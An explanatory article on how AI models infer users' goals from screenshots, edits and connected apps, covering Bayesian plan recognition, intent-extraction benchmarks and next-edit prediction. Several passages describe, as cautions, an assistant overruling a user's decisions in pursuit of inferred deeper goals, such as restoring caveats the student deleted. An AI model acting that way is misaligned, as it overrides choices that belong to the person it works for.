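# Inferring a user's current goals from their work context and edits, and the risks of optimising for the inferred goal

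## What it means to infer a user's goal from their work

Goal inference is the attempt to work out from a person's actions what they are trying to achieve. An AI assistant that can see someone's documents, messages or screen can infer their goal and help without waiting for a request. Software companies have tried this since the 1990s, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all released assistants that offer help unasked.

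Suppose a student editing a draft paper deletes three cautious sentences suggesting that an effect found in young adults might also hold in older ones, though the sample was small. An assistant that sees the deletion can explain it in at least three ways. The student may be over the page limit and cutting whatever is easiest to lose, may have found the passage unclear and want the argument to be easier to follow, or may no longer believe the claim about older adults.

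The keystrokes are identical in all three cases, but the useful help differs. A student who is short of space would welcome cuts elsewhere, perhaps in the footnotes. A student who wants clarity would want the neighbouring sentences tightened without changing their content. If the student has dropped the claim, an assistant could help most by pointing out that the abstract still makes it. Acting on the wrong reading can leave the student worse off than no help. For example, an assistant that assumes the goal is a clearer argument might strip the remaining hedges from the results section, leading the student to submit a paper that claims more than the data support. The student may also have had a different reason for the edit, such as moving the sentences to the discussion five minutes later.

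A *goal* is what the user is trying to achieve over some stretch of time, whether or not they have said it. An *observation* is anything the assistant records of the user's work, such as a screenshot, a document, a click or an edit. A *trajectory* is a sequence of observations and user actions in time order, and it usually carries more information than any single observation. For example, three deletions suggest that the user is probably trying to shorten the document if they come straight after a look at the page count, but that the user is probably responding to criticism if they come straight after reading a critical comment from a supervisor.

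The assistant has no direct access to the goal, so it works towards an *objective*, its own written or numerical version of the goal that can steer its output. "Bring the draft down to eight pages" is an objective. An objective that a system infers from context when it needs one, rather than getting it in training, is a *just-in-time objective*. Objectives often rest on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the person really wants. Page count is a proxy for whether the conference will accept the format, and the share of suggestions the student accepts is a proxy for whether the suggestions are any good. The assistant may also keep a *user model*, a stored set of inferences about the person, such as "prefers to cut hedges". If the student was really withdrawing a claim, that entry is false, and it will remain in the user model when the student starts the next paper.

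### Goals inside goals

The deletion serves several goals, each nested in a larger one. It is part of an edit that will take another minute. The edit is for a section the student hopes to finish today, the section is for a paper due in three weeks, and the paper is meant to help the student's career. Each of these correctly describes what the student is doing, so asking for *the* goal is slightly misleading.

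Existing products deal with goals of very different scope. In October 2026 OpenAI added a feature to Codex, its coding tool, that guesses the user's next message from the conversation so far. The user presses Tab to accept the guess and still has to send it (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Meta offers to turn long-term goals into plans of action, such as a yearlong exercise plan or a plan for founding a business (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026).

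An assistant has less evidence about a user's higher-level goals than about their immediate ones. From an afternoon of edits, it can infer a good deal about the student's next edit but almost nothing about their career goals. The goals can also conflict. Deleting the caveats may get the paper under the limit tonight but lead a referee to reject it in the spring, so an assistant that correctly infers only the immediate goal can do damage by serving it efficiently. Reasoning from higher-level goals is also risky, because an assistant that restores the caveats on the presumption that the student wants a respectable career overrules a decision that belonged to the student.

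### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Researchers have long asked how far up this ladder a machine should reach when it learns what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, a problem called *value learning*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ends of a spectrum in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital.

At the narrow end, the system learns a person's current subgoals and instrumental values (things the person wants because they help with something else). In Christiano's examples, the system learns that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday and would like to avoid inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a particular bug without introducing new ones. It may correct mistakes the person would recognise as mistakes, but it does not try to replace their short-term goals with very different ones on the grounds that these would serve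 their deeper values better.

In its ambitious form, goal inference means learning a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. Over months and years, the system might do things the person would never have chosen, because it calculates that these actions lead to what the person really wants.

Christiano thinks the ambitious version is much harder. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and in many such cases there may be no unified "what I want" for a machine to find. It is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. In the narrow version, where a person's preferences are inconsistent or undecided, the system only has to do at least as well as a human helper would.

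A sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use that ability. A system that helps only with the subgoals they already have would seem to leave it unused. Christiano accepts this objection to narrow learning but thinks the approach can do more than it first appears to. People have some clear instrumental goals, such as staying in control of the AI systems they deploy or better understanding what they want, and a machine could pursue those with its full ability. A machine could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, without knowing in advance what they should conclude. And people who get good help with their short-term goals may be able to build very sophisticated plans themselves.

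Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, uses the term a little differently. *What is narrow value learning?* defines it as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to new circumstances. The simplest form is imitation. An autocomplete that copies the student's habits would meet Shah's definition even though it represents no goal, but not Christiano's, which requires the system to learn what the person is trying to do. In the draft paper, a pure imitator would go on deleting cautious sentences because the student has been deleting them, without inferring why.

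Inferring goals from work is fairly narrow, in Christiano's sense. The assistant has to work out that the student wants to meet the page limit, clarify a paragraph or withdraw a claim, which doesn't require a theory of what makes the student's life go well. The marketing is sometimes more ambitious. In an August 2026 essay that Ortutay quotes, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works around the clock on their relationships, health, career and hobbies. To fulfil that promise literally, an assistant would have to judge which of a person's goals matter most, and the evidence for such judgements is much weaker than the evidence for what the person wants from a paragraph.

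### From plan recognition to the Office Assistant

Computer scientists began studying this problem in the 1970s under the name *plan recognition*. A typical program had a library of plans, each divided into steps, and searched for the plan that would explain the observed steps. A library for academic writing might include "shorten a paper", with the steps "check the page count", "delete sentences" and "shrink the figures". This approach is difficult because somebody has to write the library, and because plans often share steps, as with deleting sentences, which is part of nearly every plan a writer could have.

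Probability gives a way of ranking the candidates. Before seeing anything, the system assigns each possible goal a starting probability. It then asks how likely the observed action would be under each goal, multiplies the two figures, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant starts by assigning a 40% probability to the student wanting to meet the page limit, 40% to improving clarity and 20% to withdrawing a claim. Someone cutting for length could have cut almost anything, so the chance of their picking these three sentences is low, say 10%. Put it at 20% for someone improving clarity and 30% for someone withdrawing the claim. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.04, 0.08 and 0.06, which rescale to about 22%, 44% and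 33%. Clarity is now the leading guess, though it is still more likely wrong than right. Then the student opens the conference's formatting rules. If that is ten times as likely for someone worried about length as for either of the others, the page limit rises to 74%, with clarity at 15% and withdrawal at 11%. This one observation moves the page limit from least likely to most likely. These results depend entirely on the starting probabilities and the likelihoods, which in practice someone has to estimate.

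Microsoft Research built a system of this kind for its office software. *The Lumiere Project*, presented by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues at a 1998 conference, described Bayesian models that inferred a user's needs from their background, their actions and the questions they typed. The models treated goals as changing over time. They also combined probability with utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome would be, because a likely guess can still be a poor reason to interrupt someone. Much of the work involved getting access to a stream of events from the applications and devising a language to translate those events into variables the models could use. The team also developed persistent profiles to follow changes in a user's expertise.

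The Lumière prototypes were the basis for the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97, as Horvitz and colleagues note. The Assistant, which most people remember as an animated paperclip, was much simpler than the research version. It kept no lasting profile of the user and considered only a short run of recent actions. The Bayesian model was used mainly when somebody asked for help, while fairly simple rules decided when the character should appear with a tip. The uninvited interruptions that made the paperclip notorious therefore came largely from the part of the product that did the least inference. They are weak evidence against inferring goals with probabilities, since few Office users ever used a full version of that method.

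### What the assistants of 2026 can see

Getting a user's activity into a model has since become much easier. Lumière's engineers needed each application to report its events in a form their models could handle, whereas a current model can read a screenshot of any program roughly as a person would. In March 2026 Anthropic gave some subscribers a version of Claude that can open files, point, click and navigate whatever is on the user's screen, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Since December 2025 users of its browser extension have also been able to record themselves doing a task so that Claude can repeat it. In both cases, though, the user gives Claude a task or a demonstration, and guessing someone's goal from their ordinary work is a further step.

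A *proactive assistant* offers help or acts without being asked. Three large ones arrived within seven weeks: Meta's Muse on September 8, OpenAI's "dots" on September 29, and a research preview of Anthropic's Claude Duet on October 21. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler, who had been testing Muse and dots, wrote in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) that Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch. Siegler thinks the unprompted nudges will make these products last where earlier assistants faded, because many people faced with an empty chat box don't know what to ask for.

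The makers of such assistants mostly say that the assistant reads the accounts a user connects to it and remembers what the user tells it, not that it watches the screen.

- **Dots.** The user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do alone, as OpenAI puts it. The dot works on its own computer in the cloud. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps and carry context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Between conversations it can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that this unprompted research is read-only.
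- **Claude Duet.** Duet keeps tabs on connected apps, sends a short brief each morning and messages the user during the day when something needs attention, as Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026). It checks with the user before acting on their behalf. It also starts with whatever Claude already remembers about the person.
- **Muse.** Meta's agent likewise runs on a separate computer with its own browser. It works across the apps a person uses daily and learns from their conversations with it, Meta says. Those apps can include email, calendars and health information, as Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, notes.

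With dots and Muse, the user has often stated the largest goal. "Once a person shares a goal with Muse", in Meta's words, the agent draws up a plan and starts work on it. The agent still has to infer which email matters to the goal, what the person would count as progress, and what else they might like done. The agents seem to be inferring a growing share of users' goals. When OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan on December 2, it wrote in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they learn what matters to a person and "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Nobody had set "get money back on the television" as a goal, but it is a safe guess because almost everyone would want it.

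The sample conversation on Anthropic's *Claude Duet* product page involves a bolder inference. The owner of a chain of cafés is about to open a branch in Chicago, and Duet has built a 41-item checklist from the owner's last two openings. The checklist is useful if the third opening resembles those two, but if the owner has decided to do Chicago differently because the last one went badly, it repeats the plan they want to avoid.

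What an assistant can see also affects which explanations it is likely to find. A dot or Duet connected to the student's email and calendar might see the submission deadline and a supervisor's message doubting the claim about older adults, but never see the deletion. An assistant that can open the document but checks it only occasionally finds a shorter draft and has to reconstruct what happened. The Chinese technology site DoNews reports in *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班* that Muse checks mail and documents about every thirty minutes and Duet every few hours, and attributes Duet's slower pace to the cost of constant checking. At either interval, an assistant could easily miss the order of the edits and the pauses between them.

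OpenAI is further along with screen-watching than the description of dots suggests. IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a future ChatGPT that "watches every meeting you're in, records every call" and follows the user's activity on their computer. It might be unveiled within six months. While a user typed a sales email, it would draw on the customer's history and past conversations to suggest improvements in real time. It might also flag a mistake in a strategy document or offer to take over a task. Altman said users would control what it could see, it would act only with authorisation, and it was about one model generation away from being "incredibly useful".

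Some products already do parts of this. OpenAI's Computer History, an opt-in feature of the ChatGPT desktop app for Mac, logs clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, and can suggest automations for things the user does repeatedly, IANS reports. The feature ignores private browsing windows. In September, OpenAI released a plugin that takes meeting notes and deletes the audio afterwards. In November, Anthropic began offering a version of Claude that joins Google Meet calls as a visible participant.

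More observation does not by itself reveal what a person is trying to do now. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier feature that prepared suggestions from a user's chats and connected apps, warned that people might get tips for a project they had already finished. *Situationally aware agents*, from Google's experimental products group, says that a huge amount of context is of little use to a coding assistant that cannot tell which part matters to the current work. An assistant watching the student's screen would see the three deletions as they happened and the formatting rules open in another tab. It would also see a half-written email, last week's draft and a train timetable, and it would have to decide which of all these were relevant to the missing sentences.

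## Reading a task from screenshots and recent edits

*Intent extraction* means producing a short description of what a user is trying to do from a trajectory. Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, write the trajectory as a list of interactions:

T = (I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ), where Iᵢ = (Oᵢ, Aᵢ)

Each interaction pairs an observation O, here a screenshot, with the action A that the user took on that screen, such as clicking a named button. The output is a sentence in ordinary language, which for the student might be "Cut the draft to eight pages by removing the passage on older adults".

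Intent extraction recovers an instruction from a user's clicks, the reverse of what a computer-using agent does. Researchers can therefore take a dataset built for training agents and swap its inputs and outputs. The Google team did this with two datasets, Mind2Web, which has 2,350 demonstrations on websites averaging about seven steps, and AndroidControl, which has 15,283 demonstrations on phone apps of five or six steps each. The people recorded were carrying out assigned tasks, and the task descriptions serve as the correct answers.

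Cohen and colleagues consider a description good if it mentions only things that happened in the trajectory and includes everything someone would need to re-enact it, and nothing more. People don't fully agree on such descriptions. Someone may pick a flight because it is cheap or because it leaves at a convenient time, and the clicks look the same. In an earlier study that the team cites, different people's descriptions matched for 80% of web trajectories and 76% of phone trajectories. The team treats this level of agreement as a practical ceiling for any model.

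### Google's two-stage method

Google wanted a model small enough to run on a phone or in a browser, so that screenshots wouldn't have to leave the device. Small models did poorly when they handled a whole trajectory at once, so the team split the job into two parts.

In the first stage, a small model summarises each interaction separately. It also gets the interactions just before and just after, because the next screen often shows what a click did. Cohen and Halpern (2026), in *Small models, big results*, a blog post about the method, list the three questions the model has to answer: what on the screen is relevant, what the user just did and, as open speculation, what the user is trying to accomplish. The system then discards the third answer. In the second stage, another model, fine-tuned (given extra training) on examples of the task, reads what remains of the summaries in order and writes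 one sentence describing the overall intent.

To score a description, the team has a language model break it into small facts. For example, "a flight from London to Kigali" contains two. Precision is the share of predicted facts that are in the true description, recall is the share of true facts that appear in the prediction, and F1 combines the two into a score between 0 and 1. On the web data, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B scored 0.752 with the two-stage method and 0.659 when it reasoned through the whole trajectory in one go. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730 in one go. On the phone data, the small model roughly tied with the large one, at 0.630 against 0.634. Some of the phone labels were poor, and when experts rewrote 100 of them, both models did better, with the large one slightly ahead (0.724 against 0.701). The two-stage method costs two to three times as much to run as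 the simpler approaches on the same small model, but Gemini 1.5 Pro costs more than 30 times as much per token as that model.

The team asks the model to put its guess about the user's intent in a separate field, then discards that field. They arrived at this design by trial and error. When they asked for concise summaries, the model left out crucial details, but when they asked for everything, including the user's intent, it speculated so much that the summaries could mislead the second stage. Giving the speculation its own field helps to keep it out of the factual fields.

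There is also a statistical reason to drop the guess, which is that a single interaction provides little evidence for it. If the summary of the student's first deletion included the line "The student is shortening the paper", the second model might treat that line as an observed event and keep relying on it even when later screens point to a different explanation. If only the deletion is passed on, the second model can weigh it together with everything that came afterwards.

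Cohen and Halpern report that dropping the speculation improves performance, but they don't test that step by itself. In the closest experiment, they replaced the structured summaries with free-form ones, which lowered F1 from 0.752 to 0.731. That drop is small, since repeated scoring of the same output has a standard deviation of 0.016. Removing the neighbouring interactions lowered F1 more, to 0.711.

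The team had to discourage guessing in the second stage too. Early versions embellished their descriptions because the right answers in the training examples sometimes contained details that the summaries lacked, which taught the model to add details of its own. The team fixed this by deleting from each training answer whatever the summaries did not support. Without that step, precision fell from 0.814 to 0.756.

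Even so, the summaries lost 16% of the true facts, and the second stage dropped 18% of those that remained. Some intentions leave no evidence in the recording. One phone task was to delete all emails from a particular sender, but there were none, so the recording doesn't show that the person meant to delete anything.

### Longer and messier recordings

Each example in Mind2Web and AndroidControl is one short task with a marked beginning and end. Real work has no such markers, and two benchmarks from 2026 resemble it more closely.

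*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses phone logs from a large smartphone manufacturer. Ninety participants used their phones over two months in 2024, and when the software detected that they had switched apps, they typed a short statement of what they intended. This yielded 13,149 real intentions. Language models then invented about 59,000 more, based on profiles of real and fictional users, and an agent carried them out on simulated phones. Over four fifths of the benchmark's 72,511 intentions are synthetic, but the test data are all real.

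A model must first divide a continuous stream of actions into separate intentions and describe each one. Most off-the-shelf models placed fewer than a quarter of the boundaries correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro managed 69%, and two small models reached 100% after fine-tuning. But the participants stated their intentions when they switched apps, so a model can score well by learning to place boundaries at app switches. The student's three possible reasons for the deletion would all arise inside one document, with no app switch to mark a change of goal.

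Describing the intentions was harder. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, the best off-the-shelf model scored 0.32 and the best fine-tuned one 0.50. In 100 trajectories that a model had divided correctly, the researchers found that most low scores came from descriptions that were too general or lacked details, rather than from a complete misunderstanding. A model might write "order a coffee" where the reference answer specifies the shop, the app and no ice.

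*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real computer work, mainly by university students. Software took a screenshot every second and noted which application was open. The recordings total more than 500 hours and contain 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI chatbot. A model is given the previous five minutes of activity and must predict whether the user is about to turn to an AI and, if so, what they will ask.

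This is a clever way to get labels because users told the chatbot what they wanted, so nobody has to guess afterwards. However, it captures only the needs that people thought of taking to an AI. A student who doesn't realise that the abstract still makes a withdrawn claim won't ask about it, so the benchmark would count that moment as needing no help.

None of the models did well without special training. The published figures imply that the user turned to an AI in half of the test cases, so guessing would score 50% on timing. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 64%. Several models predicted a request almost every time. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught 96% of the real requests, but only 53% of the requests it predicted were real. The best score for identifying the type of request, such as looking up information or writing code, was 38%.

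Real training data helped much more than synthetic data. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 741 real examples, its accuracy rose from 57% to 74% on timing and from 32% to 42% on the type of request. The same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62% and 35%. The synthetic data lacked the rhythm of real work. People tend to consult an AI several times in quick succession and then not at all for a long while, whereas a language model simulating them spread its requests much more evenly. This is some reason to doubt Act2Intention's training set, most of which language models wrote.

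Both benchmarks mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models would probably score higher, but even better models can't recover information that the recordings lack.

### Unfinished tasks

An assistant that waits until the user has finished can describe the task accurately, but too late to help. To be useful, it has to infer the goal partway through, which is harder.

*FC-MIR* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a study from the phone maker vivo, gives the example of a user who records a short clip of a chat that mentions two restaurants. The user might next look up where the restaurants are or what they cost, or might do neither and reply to the friend. The first few steps of a task are compatible with many more goals than the finished trajectory, which would show what the user wanted because it would end with a map, a menu or a sent message.

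There may also be no right answer yet, because the user may not have decided what to do about the restaurants, and their decision could depend on what the assistant suggests. The datasets of assigned tasks avoid this difficulty because the goal was fixed before the first click.

Yang and colleagues had four experts rate a model's output on 30 recordings. Its summaries of what the user had done earned between 90% and 98% of the available points on every criterion. Its suggested next actions earned 90% for relevance but only 59% for usefulness, defined as whether the user would really adopt the suggestion. Its suggested searches earned 80% for usefulness. The sample is small and the experts disagreed widely. One gave the suggested actions 96 out of 120 points for usefulness and another gave 48. Still, the gap between relevance and usefulness makes sense. Someone who has already decided on the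 second restaurant has no use for directions to the first, even though they are relevant to the chat.

Knowing the order of events made suggested actions more useful. In a smaller comparison, suggestions based on a sequence of screens scored 30 out of 40, while those based on the last screen alone scored 16.

Act2Intention shows a similar gap between describing the past and predicting the future. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.50 for similarity when it described what users had done, and 0.42 when it predicted what they would do next. But the first task helps with the second. When Yan and colleagues had a model predict directly from the raw actions, without first working out the earlier intentions, its accuracy on the category of the next intention fell from 50% to 8.5%. They suggest that long lists of clicks make the relevant information hard to find.

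Wrong predictions cause many failures when an agent acts on them. In a test of the whole process, in which the system inferred past intentions, predicted the next one and carried it out, the best version completed 23% of tasks. Given the true intention instead, the agent completed 48%, so wrong predictions roughly halved its success rate. It failed the remaining tasks, even with the true intention, because it was poor at operating phone apps.

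### Predicting the next edit

Edits give an assistant a more precise record than screenshots, since the editor tracks exactly which characters changed and in what order. Most of the research is about programming, where one change often requires others. For example, if a programmer renames a function, every line that uses the old name has to change.

*Next-edit prediction* uses this. The system predicts where the programmer will make the next change and what it will be, using the recent edits and the current code rather than a typed instruction. GitHub added such a feature to its Copilot assistant in February 2025, and a year later Microsoft described extending it to suggest edits anywhere in a file, not just near the cursor.

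Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *NES*, describe a system that more than 20,000 developers use at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Their example is a programmer who wants every button on a website to carry a label that screen readers can speak aloud. It works as follows:

1. The programmer adds the new label to the shared definition that all the buttons use.
2. A *location model* takes the current code and the recent edits and predicts where the next change belongs, such as the code for the first type of button. The programmer presses Tab to jump there.
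3. An *edit model* takes the same information plus the location and proposes the change. The programmer presses Tab again to accept it, or ignores it and keeps typing.
4. The system adds the new edit to the history, which triggers the next prediction. This might be the second type of button, and then each page where a button appears.

To train these models, the team recorded developers at work and turned each pair of successive states into an example. The input was the earlier code and edits, and the answer was the developer's next edit. But people often finish one job and start an unrelated one, and a model trained on such jumps would learn connections that don't exist. The team therefore had a language model judge whether each edit followed from the earlier ones. If an edit didn't, they kept the example but changed the answer to "no suggestion", which taught the models to suggest nothing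 when the history gives no basis for a prediction.

A second round of training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and receives a numerical reward for each. The location model received 1 for the right place and −1 for any other. The edit model received 1 for exactly the edit the developer had made, up to 0.5 for a close one, and −1 for anything else.

The results below are averages over four programming languages. The first two columns of numbers are for the location model, and the last two are for the edit model.

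| Model | Right location when a move was needed | No move when none was needed | Exact edit when one was needed | No edit when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no special training | 6.6% | 1.9% | 8.5% | 36.6% |
| Claude 4, no special training | 67.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on developers' edits | 72.6% | 89.4% | 24.6% | 88.5% |
| The same with reinforcement learning | 75.6% | 81.6% | 27.7% | 86.3% |

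Claude 4 was fairly good at finding the next location but almost never correctly predicted that no move was needed. A much smaller model trained on the relabelled examples largely avoided this problem. Reinforcement learning then made the small model a little more accurate when a change was due, but also more likely to suggest unnecessary changes. Chen and colleagues accepted that tradeoff because they consider a correct jump more valuable to developers than avoiding an unnecessary suggestion.

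More history did not always help. The location model found the right place 72.6% of the time with the last three edits as input, but only 67.2% of the time with the last five. The team thinks older edits add noise. Some of them probably belong to a job the developer has already finished.

The paper reports "effective" acceptance rates of 43% for edits and 52% for locations, which are the real rates multiplied by 1.84, the average number of lines in an accepted suggestion. The adjustment is meant to allow comparison with tools that suggest larger changes at once, but it could push a rate above 100%. Without it, developers accepted about 24% of the edits and 28% of the locations. These rates are not unusual. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of Copilot's suggestions.

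In *Next Edit Prediction*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) built a public benchmark for the same task. They had no recordings of people typing, so they used commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save to a shared project. For each of 210 commits, a model gets every change except the last and has to predict the last one.

Separate scores for finding the right place to edit and writing the right change show that these are different skills. Claude 4 Sonnet found the right place in 80% of cases and wrote exactly the right change in 47%, compared with 64% and 17% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Exact matching counts an equally good change in different words as wrong. When another language model judged the output instead, Sonnet scored 65%. After fine-tuning on about 3,200 examples, an open model with 32 billion parameters produced the exact change 51% of the time, more often than any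 of the commercial models.

A commit records the result of the work but not the steps that led to it. The benchmark assumes that people edit a file from top to bottom, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real programmers jump around and go back to earlier lines. The benchmark also leaves out anything the programmer tried and abandoned before committing, which could be good evidence of what they were trying to do.

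### Learning from accepted and rejected edits

A product can collect *implicit feedback*, which is evidence of approval or disapproval drawn from users' behaviour, without asking them for ratings. For example, a programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab and rejects it by continuing to type.

In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor explained how it used this feedback to train Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next action. Tab runs every time someone types a character or moves the cursor, so bad suggestions are a constant nuisance. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

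One remedy is to filter the model's suggestions before the user sees them. According to Cursor, Copilot did this in 2022 with a simple statistical formula that computed a score from eleven facts about the situation, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers preferred to change the model so that it would not produce bad suggestions, since the model already had a much richer representation of the code than any filter would.

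They used *policy gradient* methods, a family of reinforcement learning techniques that make a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The rewards should encourage a suggestion only if it has a good enough chance of being accepted, and Cursor set the bar at 25%, according to a summary of its post by Plushcap. To see how rewards can set such a bar, suppose that an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

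0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward learns to stay silent below that point, without anyone specifying which situations those are. The method needs fresh data because it learns from how people respond to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases new versions often.

Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two changes (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so if usage stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all the improvement then came from showing fewer suggestions they would have rejected. That is a benefit, but it doesn't mean the model got better at working out what people wanted in cases where it used to fail.

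Other companies are also exploring training on user feedback. Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*, about the edit-prediction model in its code editor, mentions tests of a method that trains a model to do more of what users like and less of what they don't. It also tells users that every prediction they accept or dismiss "helps shape what comes next".

However, pressing Tab to accept a suggestion is weak evidence about a programmer's goal. Programmers may accept a suggestion because it is close enough to fix by hand, or accept it and delete it a minute later. They may reject a good one because it appeared just after they had started typing the same thing. Acceptance is an even weaker sign that the system understood why they were editing.

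### What the recordings leave out

Much of what explains an edit happens away from the screen. The student may have deleted the sentences after talking to the supervisor or rereading a printout. Screen recordings can also have gaps. ProAgentBench's recorder blocked sensitive applications, such as banking and medical ones, and let participants delete any screenshot. This was right for privacy, but Tang and colleagues note that it may tilt the data towards less sensitive work. Cohen and colleagues point out that Mind2Web keeps each task to a single website, whereas real users move between applications and change their goals as they go.

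Deletions are harder to interpret than additions, because added text often shows what it is for, while a deletion leaves nothing behind. Lu and colleagues kept the task simple by using only commits that added code and excluding any with deletions, so their scores don't measure performance on cases like the student's. Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant, did handle deletions, but found that its model sometimes had a strong tendency to undo the user's recent changes, according to its *The AI research behind Next Edit*. The company adjusted its training data to discourage this. One plausible cause is that, for a model trained to fill in likely text, the most likely replacement for a deleted sentence is the same sentence. In the draft paper, such a model would offer to put the claim about older adults back. Training it not to do so would prevent that suggestion, but wouldn't help it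 infer why the student deleted the claim.

A system can also predict the next edit well without knowing what the edit is for. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the chance of a particular next edit is a sum over the possible goals:

P(next edit | history) = Σ P(next edit | goal, history) × P(goal | history)

A next-edit model learns the left-hand side directly from examples, without having to work out the terms on the right. Suppose the student is 40% likely to delete the next cautious sentence whether the aim is to save space, improve clarity or withdraw the claim. A model that predicts 40% is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, even if it cannot tell the three goals apart. The student's response to that suggestion wouldn't reveal the goal either, because they are equally likely to accept it under all three. Distinguishing the goals would require a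 different suggestion, such as removing the claim from the abstract, which the student would accept if they no longer believed it and reject if they were only short of space.

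## Inferring goals from behaviour: the method and its limits

A system can predict the student's next deletion without any estimate of what the deletions are for. To decide whether to look for the withdrawn claim in the abstract or for spare lines in the footnotes, an assistant needs an estimate of the goal itself. The standard way to get one is to apply Bayes' rule to everything the student has done so far:

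P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

This is the same rule as before, with the rescaling left out (∝ means "is proportional to"). The starting probability P(goal) is called the *prior*, P(actions | goal) the *likelihood*, and the rescaled result the *posterior*.

A company could estimate the prior by counting how often its users turn out to have each goal. Likelihoods are harder to estimate, because nobody records how often researchers who have stopped believing a claim delete three sentences. The usual solution is to estimate them from a general theory of how people act on their goals.

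People seem to infer each other's goals using a theory of how goals lead to actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models this inference as planning in reverse. Planning means looking for actions that will achieve a goal. The observer instead considers what a person with each possible goal would do, given what that person believes, and favours the goals that fit what they did. This only works if the observer expects people to plan more or less rationally, which the paper calls the principle of rationality. Without that expectation, seeing someone walk towards a café would be no evidence that they wanted coffee.

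### A noisily rational person

"More or less rationally" needs a number before a computer can use it. The most common model makes better actions more likely but leaves some chance of worse ones:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Here exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose the student wants to withdraw the claim and has three options: delete the sentences, which has a value of 2 for that goal, soften them, which has a value of 1, or leave them alone, which has a value of 0. The model gives these probabilities:

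| β | Delete | Soften | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

At β = 0 the student acts at random, so the actions carry no information and the posterior equals the prior. When β is high, the student almost always takes the best option, so each action is strong evidence. That makes a high β risky. If the student means to withdraw the claim but leaves the sentences alone for now, perhaps to check something first, an assistant using β = 3 would treat that as a 1-in-400 event and almost rule out the correct explanation.

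The model also predicts which mistakes people make. The odds between two options depend only on β and the difference in their values, so the student should often choose the worse of two nearly equal options but rarely choose one that is much worse. This is a reasonable first approximation, but it treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic.

### The deleted sentences, worked through

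Suppose this time that the assistant's priors are 0.5 for meeting the page limit, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for withdrawing the claim. It sees the three deletions and then sees the student open the file containing the study's data. The posterior after the deletions is the prior for the second step. The likelihoods are again invented for illustration.

| | Page limit | Clarity | Withdrawing the claim |
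|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the deletions | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Posterior after the deletions | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Likelihood of opening the data file | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Posterior after opening the data file | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

The deletions barely change the probability of each goal. Withdrawing the claim explains them best, but it started out much less likely than the leading goal and remains so. Someone who doubts the claim is ten times as likely to open the data file as someone short of space, and that one action raises the probability of withdrawal from 28% to 75%.

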